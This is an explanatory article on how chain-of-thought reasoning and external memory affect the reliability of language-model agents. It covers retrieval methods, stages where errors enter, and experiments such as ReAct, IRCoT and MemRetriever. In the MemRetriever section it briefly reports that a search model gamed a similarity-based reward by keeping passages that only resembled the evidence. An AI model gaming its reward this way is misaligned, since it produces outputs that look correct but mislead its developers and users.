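# Chain-of-thought reasoning and external memory in language-model agents: what the evidence shows about reliability

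## How an agent reasons and remembers, and where an error can enter

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, in which the model reads observations, chooses actions and receives their results. Many agents also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before an answer or action, and keep an external memory, which is text or records outside the model that the agent can write to and read later. Coding and personal assistants commonly do both. Chain of thought and external memory can each help an agent with long or repeated work, but they introduce different kinds of error.

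### The model and what it can read

Given a text, a language model computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, store what it learned in training and normally don't change while people use it. Anything particular to one user or task therefore has to reach the model as text.

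That text must fit in the context window, the limited amount a model can read at once. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lists windows as of January 2024, from 2,000 tokens for the first Llama model to 200,000 for Yi-34B-200k. Windows have since grown much larger. In November 2026 the news site EconoTimes reported that NEAR AI Cloud's catalogue lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a million tokens, a length Google equates with up to 1,500 pages.

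Windows of this size may not make external memory unnecessary. The company Subquadratic argues roughly that they do in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), which announces a window of four million tokens and a score of 92.6% at that length on RULER, a test of long-context ability. But the same announcement reports a 45-second wait for the first token when the window is full. Du (2026), in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, cites findings that models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end. Products also don't always give users the whole window. Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, reported complaints about Google's chat service, though from only a few people.

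### Reasoning in writing

In chain-of-thought prompting, a person puts a few worked examples before the question, and the model imitates their form. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used an example about Roger, who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt also gives the steps: two cans of three make six, and five plus six makes 11. The next question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought six more. The model answered 27 when the example gave only the answer. When the example included the steps, the model wrote out the subtraction and addition and correctly answered 9.

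Written steps give the model more tokens over which to calculate, and the model can read each step while writing the next. The extra calculation alone does not explain the gain in accuracy. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, accuracy was about the same as without reasoning. Placing the reasoning after the answer also helped little, so the gain seems to depend on the content of the steps and on writing them before the answer.

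A reasoning model writes a chain of thought by default because its developers trained it to. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make well-scored outputs more likely. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning as an ability that training has largely moved into the model, while some other agent abilities still depend heavily on the surrounding software. Reasoning models often have a switch that turns the reasoning off, but some do not. EconoTimes reports that thinking stays on in Claude Fable 5.2 and that developers adjust its effort.

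### The agent loop and its memory

Du writes the loop as two equations, which in words are:

action = model(observation, retrieve(memory, observation), goals)

new memory = update(memory, observation, action, feedback, reward)

In the first line, retrieval selects entries from external memory and places them in the context window. The reader is the model that uses those entries to answer or act. The second line covers everything that happens to the store afterwards. A well-built system summarises entries, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes entries. A memory framework is the software that decides what an agent stores, how it updates the store and what it retrieves. A trajectory is the record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in one run.

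Some agents retrieve entries from memory once, at the start of a task, and others do so at every step. In all of them the two equations depend on each other, because stored entries shape later actions and those actions shape what the agent stores next. As a result, one bad entry can cause errors over many steps.

### Two ways of finding an entry

Keyword scoring ranks entries by the words they share with the query. The usual formula is BM25, which search engines have used for decades:

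score = sum over query words of IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the entry, and L is the entry's length divided by the average length. The constant k, often set between 1.2 and 2, limits the credit for repeating a word. The constant b, often set at 0.75, limits the advantage of long entries. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for rare words. A common formula for it is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of entries and n is the number that contain the word. In a store of 1,000 entries, a word found in four of them gets a weight of about 5.4, and a word found in 400 gets about 0.9. A query about the "ferry to work" will therefore favour entries that mention the ferry.

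Embeddings can match a query to an entry that uses different words for the same thing, which BM25 can't do. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The framework embeds each entry, embeds the query when it arrives, and returns the few closest entries. The query "How do I get to the office?" can then find an entry about a commute.

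Which method works better depends on the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) compares both in the same system. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system's answers exactly matched a reference answer 44.0% of the time with the embedding retriever and 31.8% with BM25. On a three-way fact-checking task whose claims centre on named people and things, BM25 did slightly better, 75.1% to 74.5%. Many agents combine the two and add filters for dates or topics. Neither method measures usefulness directly. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the entry that matters is a crash log from two sessions ago that has little in common with the question.

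Some frameworks also weigh an entry's age and importance. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues added up three scores, each scaled from 0 to 1: the entry's cosine similarity to the current situation, an importance rating the model assigned when the entry was written, and a recency score that shrank by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the entry was last retrieved. An entry not retrieved for a simulated week kept about 43% of its recency score before scaling. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

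### Origins

Researchers developed the main parts of these agents over about three years. In 2020 Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which joined a text generator to an index of 21 million short Wikipedia passages. Chain-of-thought prompting followed in January 2022. That October, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) interleaved the written thoughts with actions such as a Wikipedia search, so that each result could inform the next thought. In March 2023, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write down after a failed attempt what it should have done differently, then read that note on the next try. Such a note is an early form of what later work calls a lesson, a short rule or strategy that a model infers from one or more trajectories and stores for reuse. In April, Generative Agents simulated 25 townspeople who each kept a running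 log of observations. MemGPT, released in October, managed memory as an operating system does, with the context window as main memory and an external store as the disk. When the window was, for instance, 70% full, the software warned the model, which could then call a function to save important information. When the window was full, the software moved out a batch of old messages and left a summary in their place. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* follows the idea of an agent managing its own memory through to the memory files of today's coding agents.

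### One turn of a personal assistant

Suppose a user writes on Sunday evening, "Plan my commute for tomorrow. I have to be in by nine." The assistant's external memory holds several hundred entries from earlier conversations, and three are relevant: the user cycles to work only in dry weather, the office has been on Harbour Street since March, and the 8:10 train reaches Harbour Street station at 8:40.

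The turn begins with observation, when the software places the request, the date and a forecast of rain until eleven in the context window. The framework then retrieves stored entries by turning the request into a query, scoring the entries and adding the best five to the window. Next, the model reasons in writing that rain rules out the bicycle, that the train arrives at 8:40, and that a ten-minute walk leaves ten minutes to spare. It acts by checking the timetable through an online service and sending the plan. The user replies, "Great. From next month I'll be at home on Mondays, by the way." The model condenses this remark into an entry, and the turn ends when the framework writes the entry to the store.

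An error can enter this turn at four places, which *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses to build a benchmark of memory systems. The first is summarising, which happened weeks ago when the user explained about the bicycle. If the model shortened "cycles to work only in dry weather" to "cycles to work", the assistant may now suggest cycling in the rain. Garg and colleagues give a more serious example, in which "deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts". Repeated summaries increase the risk. Du describes an instruction never to call a company's production database directly, which could remain after the first round of summarising but be lost by the third because it came up only once.

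Even if a summary is accurate, the framework can store it incorrectly. After the user announced the new office in March, the framework may never have added its address, or may have kept the old one as current. It can also mistake compatible facts for contradictory ones, for example by deleting "takes the train to work" because the user mentioned cycling.

An error can also enter at retrieval. The rule about dry weather may be in the store word for word, but if five entries about Monday meetings score higher for the query, the model never receives the rule. The last place an error can enter is reasoning, when all three entries are in the context window and the model adds up the minutes wrongly or overlooks the forecast. Repairing the store will not help in this case, because the memory framework has already supplied the right entries.

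An agent can fail to keep a memory when it summarises or stores information, and it can fail to find a stored memory during retrieval. Even when the agent retrieves the memory, the model can fail to use it in its reasoning.

### How errors multiply

Suppose that summarising succeeds 95% of the time, storing 90%, retrieving 90% and reasoning 95%, each counted only over the cases in which the earlier stages succeeded. The chance that all four succeed is the product:

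0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73

Although no stage fails more than one time in ten, the whole process fails more than one time in four. Of 1,000 facts, 50 are lost in summarising, 95 in storing, about 86 in retrieving and about 38 in reasoning. If a question needs three facts, and each passes through the first three stages independently of the others, the chance of using all three correctly falls to about 43%.

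A score of 73% does not show how much each stage contributed to the errors. An agent that stores and reasons perfectly but misses 27% of what it looks for would get the same score, and so would one that stores and retrieves perfectly but reasons poorly. These agents need different repairs, and with the figures above, perfect retrieval would raise the score to 81% but perfect reasoning only to 77%. Finding the faulty stage requires checking what the store contained and what reached the context window. Yao and colleagues did something similar when they read 50 failed ReAct trajectories by hand and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful.

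An agent can also answer correctly when retrieval fails. On Natural Questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, because the generator could draw on knowledge stored in its weights. An agent's final accuracy can therefore be higher than the product of its stages' accuracies, and the difference is not evidence that its external memory is reliable.

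### Wrong memory, stale memory and reliability

A bad entry can be wrong or stale. A wrong entry was never true, or the agent left out a necessary condition when writing it, as with the bicycle entry that omitted the weather. A stale entry was true when written but no longer is. Checking an entry against the original conversation can reveal that it is wrong but not that it is stale, because a stale entry still matches the conversation.

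Lewis and colleagues showed how much an outdated store can reduce accuracy. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each one. The system named the 2018 office-holder 68% of the time with the 2018 index and 4% of the time with the same model and the 2016 index.

Sometimes the store contains a clue that an entry is stale. A conflict is explicit when two entries give different values for the same fact, such as two addresses for one office. It is implicit when a later event makes an entry false without contradicting it in words. For example, "The user sold the bicycle" makes "cycles to work in dry weather" stale, even though it doesn't mention commuting.

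Changes like these are one reason to separate average accuracy from reliability, which means being right consistently, across repeated runs and as the world and the memory change. Suppose two assistants each average 80% accuracy on 100 requests, with every request run five times. The first always succeeds on the same 80 requests. The second has an independent 80% chance of success on each run, so it will be right all five times on only about 33 requests. Although their average accuracy is the same, the first assistant's user can learn which requests not to give it.

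Memory can also help an agent on some tasks and hurt it on others, which an average success rate doesn't show. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks without memory and 64 with it. Memory may have fixed ten failures and caused six new ones. In that case, the gain, the share of previously failed tasks that now succeed, is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The regression, the share of previously solved tasks that now fail, is 6 out of 60, or 10%.

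## Deciding whether to add written reasoning, retrieval or both

Written reasoning, like memory, helps an agent solve some tasks it would otherwise fail but makes it fail some it would otherwise solve. Both also take time and use tokens. Whether to add either depends mainly on what the task needs. Some tasks supply every fact but need several steps of calculation. Others need one fact that the model doesn't have, or a chain of facts in which each one shows what to look up next.

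### What written reasoning adds

A language model runs a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete before writing that token. Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit. For example, a model that first writes 37 × 20 = 740 and 37 × 4 = 148 only has to add the two results to get 37 × 24, instead of working out the whole product at once.

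If this explanation is right, written reasoning should help most with problems that break into dependent steps, and published results fit this prediction. For *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) screened 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in a total of 1,218 experiments. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

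Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and the pattern held. The gain reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but was small or absent on questions of common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. Even the small gains elsewhere may overstate the benefit of chain of thought, since it uses more computation than a direct answer. A fairer test would allow the same amount of computation for direct answers, for instance by pooling several of them.

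The same study separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Chain of thought helped mostly with the second step, but models did better still when they wrote only the plan and a conventional solver did the calculation. An agent that can run code can therefore often do the arithmetic in code instead of in its written reasoning.

Questions about stored memories often require combining several facts but no calculation. Sprague and colleagues tested chain of thought on one dataset of this kind, MuSiQue, whose questions draw on two to four paragraphs, and found no overall improvement.

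### Prompted reasoning and built-in thinking

Users of reasoning models have to decide separately whether to add "think step by step" to the prompt and whether to leave the model's own thinking switched on.

Telling a reasoning model to "think step by step" seems to do little for its accuracy. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 PhD-level science questions, repeating each question 25 times under each instruction. Among the three reasoning models, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini Flash 2.5, compared with an instruction to answer directly. Responses took 20 to 80% longer, which added about 10 to 20 seconds.

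The five models without built-in reasoning gained more on average, with gains ranging from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5% for Gemini Flash 2.0. The repeated trials also showed that a model could become less reliable. When Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions a model got right all 25 times, Sonnet 3.5 improved by 10.1% but Gemini Pro 1.5 fell by 17.2%. Step-by-step answers varied more, which sometimes led to mistakes on questions the model otherwise answered correctly every time.

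The experiment changed only the instruction, so its results don't measure how much a reasoning model's own thinking helps. To measure that, researchers have to compare the same model with its thinking turned on and turned off.

### Thinking switched on and off

Counting is a useful test because an agent often has to find every relevant entry and keep a tally, such as when a user asks how many times they went swimming last month. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered between one and 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many there were. They made twelve comparisons of answers with and without thinking. Most models, including the Gemma-4 family, could switch thinking on or off, and for two the comparison was between separate thinking and non-thinking versions.

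Without thinking, the models could count only small numbers of records. In passages of 1,000 tokens, their median accuracy fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and zero with 20. Thinking raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, but it helped less in long passages. With five records, thinking raised the accuracy of Gemma-4 E4B, a small model, from 36.7% to 100% at 1,000 tokens, but only from 33.3% to 43.3% at 20,000. The larger Gemma-4 26B-A4B improved from 43.3% to 93.3% at 20,000 tokens.

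A simple formula shows why errors grow. If a model must find N records one at a time, and each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance of a correct count is:

(1 − p)^N

A model that fails on 1% of records will count 20 records correctly 82% of the time, but at a 5% failure rate this drops to 36%. Longer passages make each record harder to find, and each additional record adds another chance of a wrong count.

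Shan and colleagues also examined the internal workings of two of the models. With thinking off, the model's attention, which sets how strongly earlier tokens influence the next one, spread over all the records at once. With thinking on, the model listed the records and its attention moved from one to the next. A simple classifier could read the running count from Qwen3-8B's internal state 98% of the time with thinking on and 46% with it off. Experiments that altered these internal states suggested that the model updates a counter as it writes. These findings directly support the idea that written steps carry a calculation forward.

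Recalling a fact is a different kind of task because it may not require any calculation. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave trivia questions to Qwen3 models of five sizes, without retrieval. From their counts of changed answers, we can calculate the gain (the share of wrong answers that thinking corrected) and the regression (the share of right answers that thinking made wrong).

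| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Gain | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7% | 31.6% | 16.4% | 21.8% |
| 4 billion | 39.8% | 46.1% | 20.2% | 14.7% |
| 8 billion | 52.2% | 56.4% | 24.6% | 14.4% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 62.8% | 25.6% | 11.4% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 65.1% | 26.3% | 10.2% |

Thinking improved the average score at every model size, but it made the 8-billion-parameter model get about one in seven of its previously correct answers wrong. The reasoning in these cases often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Wang and colleagues argue that when a model is unsure of a fact, further thinking brings no new evidence and can lead it to a wrong association. The share of correct answers lost may overstate the harm, since some answers would probably change between any two runs of the same model. That share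 also falls as model size increases, and today's flagship models have far more than 32 billion parameters.

Thinking can also help a model reach the right answer after a mistake. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared thinking models with ordinary ones of 3 to 9 billion parameters and had GPT-4o label the errors in their reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the thinking models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of the traces that contained an error, against 17.8% for the ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a logic test where it helps to recognise an argument's form quickly, the thinking models recovered less often than the ordinary ones (11.1% against 24.5%). Thinking models also expressed doubt far more often, but this is poor evidence that a model is checking its work, because answers with expressed doubt were 13.9 points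 less likely to be right in the text-only tests.

### Reasoning that guides the search

Retrieval can supply facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. A single search is often enough, but it can fail when the question doesn't name the thing the agent needs to look up. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and its Wikipedia article doesn't mention the country. The agent has to learn that a company called Mack Rides built it, then search for that company.

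ReAct answers questions by alternating written thoughts with searches. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require at least two Wikipedia passages, the prompt contains six complete worked examples. Given a new question, the model writes a thought about what information it needs, then an action. A search action returns the first five sentences of a named Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if no such page exists. A lookup action returns the next sentence containing a given phrase on that page. The model then writes another thought and repeats the cycle until it gives an answer.

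Yao and colleagues tested ReAct, which combines reasoning with search, using Google's PaLM-540B. On HotpotQA, ReAct answered 27.4% of questions correctly, compared with 29.4% for chain of thought without search. On Fever, where the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct did better, 60.9% to 56.3%. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures the researchers examined and none of the ReAct failures. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, and sometimes repeated the same thought and action until it ran out of steps. The researchers had also deliberately given it a weak search tool so that it would have to reason its way to the information.

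The best results came from using search selectively. On Fever, Yao and colleagues had the model write 21 chains of thought and used ReAct only if no answer won at least half the votes. This scored 64.6%, compared with 60.4% for voting alone. On HotpotQA, the best method started with ReAct and switched to voting if ReAct found no answer within seven steps. It scored 35.1%, compared with 33.4% for voting alone. Disagreement among a model's answers can therefore signal when to retrieve, though generating 21 samples per question takes a lot of computation.

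ReAct's results on planning tasks are harder to attribute to reasoning. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces ReAct's performance in AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. Even replacing words with synonyms affected the results.

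Khot and colleagues' method, IRCoT, connects reasoning and search more tightly by turning each sentence of reasoning into a query:

1. Search with the question and collect a few paragraphs.
2. Have the model write one sentence of reasoning from the question, the paragraphs and any earlier sentences.
3. Search with that sentence and add the new paragraphs to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model states an answer or has written eight sentences.
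5. Give the collection, of at most 15 paragraphs, to a reader that answers the question afresh.

"Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions" describes a method that alternates between writing a step of reasoning and searching for more text. With GPT-3, this method found between 11 and 23 percentage points more of the necessary paragraphs than a single search did, across four datasets. The F1 score, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, rose by 7.1 points on HotpotQA, 13.2 on the similar 2WikiMultihopQA and 7.1 on MuSiQue. On the fourth dataset, IIRC, better retrieval made no difference to F1, probably because GPT-3 already knew many of the answers. A hand check of 40 questions per dataset found that factual errors in the written reasoning fell by 50% on HotpotQA and 40% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

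In a comparison in the paper's appendix, GPT-3 scored 2.9 to 9.7 points higher after a single search if it reasoned in writing before answering. After IRCoT's repeated searches, the same reasoning added only 0.1 to 4.5 points, so most of the benefit of reasoning apparently came from choosing what to retrieve. Flan-T5-XXL, a smaller model, scored lower when it reasoned before answering, but its reasoning still made good search queries, and IRCoT raised its score on HotpotQA from 49.7 to 59.1. A sentence of reasoning can probably lead a search to the right page even if it isn't good enough to produce the right answer. IRCoT's main drawback is that it is slow, because it calls the model once for every sentence.

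### Agents trained to search

ReAct and IRCoT rely on examples in the prompt. Yao and colleagues found early on that training could do better. When they trained smaller PaLM models on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct went from the worst of four methods on HotpotQA to the best. In 2025 researchers began to build search into reasoning models. *Search-o1* (2025) is a framework that lets such a model search in the middle of its chain of thought. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a separate module reasons about the documents to support the main chain, and that the combination outperformed both unaided reasoning and ordinary retrieval on complex tasks.

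*Search-R1* (2025) then applied reinforcement learning to searching. During training, the model writes reasoning, can emit a marker to trigger a search, and reads the results before continuing. The reward depends mainly on the final answer. *ReSearch* (2025) used a similar method and gave the model no examples of good reasoning to imitate, so it had to discover when a search was useful. Among later systems, StepSearch rewards useful individual steps and DynaSearcher builds a graph of facts as it goes, according to *RE-Searcher* (2025).

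*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) gives a standard description of the loop these agents share. At each step, the model writes its reasoning and chooses to search, summarise or answer. Searching adds the reasoning and the results to the context, summarising replaces the whole history with a shorter text, and answering ends the loop.

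*Search-R1* reports average improvements of 41% and 20% for two models over standard retrieval methods. These are relative figures, so a baseline of 30% correct would rise to about 42% or 36%. The comparison kept the retriever, the training data and the starting model the same. But unlike ordinary retrieval, the trained agent reasons between searches, can search repeatedly and has learned from rewards when to search, so the result is good evidence for the combination but doesn't show how much reasoning contributes.

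### Reading what the search returns

After retrieval, the model still has to interpret the entries. It can help to have the model write a short note on each entry and then reason from the notes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LongMemEval* on 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. Many of the questions combine details from several conversations, up to six.

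When models received only the conversations that contained the answer, notes helped the stronger ones. GPT-4o improved from 87.0% to 92.4% and Llama 3.1 70B from 74.4% to 84.8%, while three smaller models changed by two points or less. Even with the right conversations in the context window, GPT-4o scored as much as ten points lower with the worst combination of entry layout and reading method than with the best, which used notes and put the entries in a structured data format.

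When the reader received the full history of about 50 conversations and 115,000 tokens, GPT-4o still gained from notes, rising from 60.6% to 64.0%, but the other four models lost between 1.8 and 4.8 points. Llama 3.1 70B, which had gained the most before, lost the most. Taking notes on a mostly irrelevant history gives a model many chances to record the wrong thing, so for these four models the technique was useful only after good retrieval. All five models date from 2024. A newer reasoning model may take such notes in its own thinking, and if it does, instructing it to take them would help less.

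### Searching an agent's own memory

Unlike Wikipedia, an agent's memory has short entries that span months or years and may refer to the same person or event in different words. In *MemRetriever*, Jiang, Li and Li (2026) tested whether reasoning between searches also helps with this kind of memory. Their search agent looks at the evidence so far and writes down what is missing. It can then send several queries at once, send a single precise query, or review the evidence and discard what it doesn't need. After at most six rounds, it passes up to five entries to a separate reader, GPT-4.1-mini.

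On LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, a single search for the five closest entries led to correct answers 77.2% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues had a general-purpose model direct the search, accuracy rose to between 81.8% and 83.6% across the four models they tried, which included DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max. On LOCOMO, a similar test, accuracy rose from 80.5% to between 82.7% and 84.7%.

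Finding more of the evidence can't explain all of this improvement. The single search found all the necessary evidence for 84.0% of the LongMemEval questions and DeepSeek-v4-Flash for only 74.6%, yet DeepSeek-v4-Flash's selections led to more correct answers (81.8% against 77.2%). It may have helped the reader by removing entries that only looked relevant. As with the notes in LongMemEval, what the search leaves out can matter as much as what it finds, and a retrieved entry can also mislead the reader.

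Jiang and colleagues also trained a small search model of 4 billion parameters. After learning only to imitate a stronger model's searches, it did slightly worse than the single search on both tests. Reinforcement learning raised its scores to 81.9% on LongMemEval and 83.0% on LOCOMO. The reward for a search was the share of the necessary facts that it added, minus a small penalty for each query. An earlier reward for discarding entries relied on textual similarity to the correct evidence, and the model learned to keep passages that resembled the evidence but lacked the key facts. GPT-4.1-mini was the reader in both training and testing and also judged the answers, so the trained model may suit that reader better than others.

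MemRetriever's scores on HotpotQA and MuSiQue are higher than those listed for *Search-R1* and *ReSearch*, but the difference doesn't show that its method is better, because the systems use different base models and MemRetriever's scores come from samples of 200 questions and a separate reader.

A short session may need no search at all. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, ran a six-turn conversation in which a user mentions five lasting constraints on a trip, such as being vegetarian, and later asks for the full list. The software showed the model only the last four messages, so the constraints were out of sight by then. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.5, took the test five times under each condition:

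| Condition | Average constraints recalled, out of five |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0 |
| No memory, but told that the window is short | 0 |
| Told to restate every constraint at the end of each reply | 5.0 |
| Tools for saving and looking up memories | 3.6 to 4.8 |
| The same tools, with a check for duplicates | 4.8 to 5.0 |

Restating the facts worked better than the plain memory tools, even though the store never lost an entry. The agents couldn't see what they had already saved, so they saved the same constraint several times in different words. Their single lookup then returned eight entries, in which duplicates took the place of other constraints. A duplicate check prevented most of these omissions by skipping any new entry whose similarity to a stored one was 0.70 or more.

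Restating becomes expensive as a conversation grows, because the model writes out every fact in every reply. Over 25 turns, restating cost 1.23 to 1.58 times as much as having no memory, while the tools with the duplicate check cost 1.00 to 1.26 times as much. Recall was essentially complete with both methods.

An agent that consults its memory at every reasoning step also has to consider the time each lookup takes. Khan and Lipizzi give a formula for the number of lookups per step that a designer can afford:

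lookups per step = b / (1 − b) × r / c

Here b is the share of total time that memory may use, r is the time for one reasoning step and c is the time for one lookup. Suppose memory may use 10% of the time and a step takes one second. If the agent reaches the store and embedding service over a network, each lookup takes about 0.31 seconds, which allows 0.36 lookups per step, or about one every three steps. If the store and embedding model are on the same machine, each lookup takes about 0.0001 seconds, which allows more than 900 per step.

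In a second experiment, the agent sorted 24 security alerts, half of them reworded duplicates, and lookups could take at most 100 milliseconds per turn. With a fast local store, the agent investigated none of the 12 duplicates. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, no lookup fit within the limit, and the agent investigated 7.2 duplicates on average. The strict limit accounts for much of this difference, since the slow store would have returned the same correct answers if the agent could have waited. An assistant whose reasoning already takes several seconds can often wait that long for a lookup.

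### Isolating the joint effect

Few of these experiments show how much reasoning and memory add to each other. To find out, researchers have to run the same model on the same tasks under four conditions: neither, reasoning only, memory only, and both. The joint effect is the benefit of reasoning when the agent has memory, minus its benefit when the agent has none:

joint effect = (both − memory only) − (reasoning only − neither)

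A positive result means that written reasoning and retrieval each help more when the other is present. A negative result can mean that they partly do the same job, that they interfere with each other, or that an already high score leaves less room to improve.

Yao et al. and Khot et al. both tested all four conditions, using Wikipedia text in place of memory. The joint effects below are calculated from their published scores. Khot et al. used a single search for retrieval.

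| Study, model and dataset | Neither | Reasoning only | Retrieval only | Both | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, PaLM-540B, HotpotQA | 28.7 | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 | +1.0 |
| Yao and colleagues, PaLM-540B, Fever | 57.1 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 | +2.8 |
| Khot and colleagues, GPT-3, HotpotQA | 41.0 | 47.5 | 50.7 | 53.6 | −3.6 |
| Khot and colleagues, GPT-3, 2WikiMultihopQA | 38.5 | 41.2 | 46.4 | 54.8 | +5.7 |
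| Khot and colleagues, GPT-3, MuSiQue | 19.0 | 25.2 | 20.4 | 29.4 | +2.8 |
| Khot and colleagues, GPT-3, IIRC | 40.9 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 49.8 | −1.5 |
| Khot and colleagues, Flan-T5-XXL, HotpotQA | 25.3 | 22.9 | 49.7 | 43.1 | −4.2 |

The joint effect of reasoning and retrieval is small, and it is positive in some comparisons and negative in others. Some of the differences may be noise, since GPT-3's scores for these conditions varied by up to 2.9 points depending on the examples in the prompt. Using both gave the best result of the four conditions in four of the seven comparisons. Reasoning alone did better for ReAct on HotpotQA and GPT-3 on IIRC, and retrieval alone did best for Flan-T5-XXL.

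The table also leaves out the most useful combination, in which reasoning directs repeated searches. With IRCoT, which works this way, GPT-3 scored 68.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 36.5 on MuSiQue, well above the table's scores for "both". Reasoning can direct the search, interpret the results or do both, so a complete experiment would switch these two uses on and off separately.

These results come from 2022 models, and newer ones may behave differently. GPT-3 gained from written reasoning on MuSiQue with and without retrieval, but Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain on that benchmark with 2024 models. More recent studies cover only part of the comparison. Shan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, but without external memory. Khan and Lipizzi varied memory but kept reasoning fixed. Wu and colleagues varied both note-taking and text selection, but did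 not test a condition without the history. In *Search-R1* and MemRetriever, reasoning, the number of searches and the choice of what to keep all changed together.

Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 300 papers in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* and concluded that progress is often hard to compare, because a gain may come from the prompt, the retrieval, the component that checks answers or the structure of the benchmark. None of the studies above ran all four conditions on an agent's own memory, so the size of the joint effect there is unknown.

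### Matching the choice to the task

A personal assistant asked "What is my office address?" only needs to look up the address and state it. One search should find it, and long reasoning would mostly add delay. If the address isn't stored, more reasoning is unlikely to help and may produce a confident guess.

Written reasoning without retrieval suits a request that already contains all the facts, such as splitting a bill or fitting five appointments into a day. If the agent can run code, it should plan the calculation in writing and leave the arithmetic to a program. A question such as "How many times did I cycle to work in May?" also needs retrieval, because the agent has to find every relevant entry before it can count them. It should filter the entries by date and topic and then count them in code, which avoids the errors models make when they count long lists themselves.

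The case for using both is strongest when the answer to one search determines the next. To answer "How do I get to the dentist my sister recommended?", the agent must find the dentist's name before it can look for the address. A single search may miss the address because nothing in the question resembles it. For such questions, the evidence favours reasoning between searches, then removing irrelevant entries before the reader model answers.

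An agent that needs only a handful of facts for a few turns can keep them in a running note in the context window. External memory becomes worthwhile when the conversation is so long that repeating the facts takes more resources than looking them up, or when the facts have to last beyond the session.

Many workloads mix all of these kinds of request, and a developer can't tell from published averages which option is best for a particular model. The developer can run the four conditions several times each on a sample of real tasks, and record the gain and the regression as well as the average. If written reasoning or retrieval helps with only some kinds of request, the agent can use it for those and answer the rest directly.

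## Reasoning afresh at each step or relying on earlier notes

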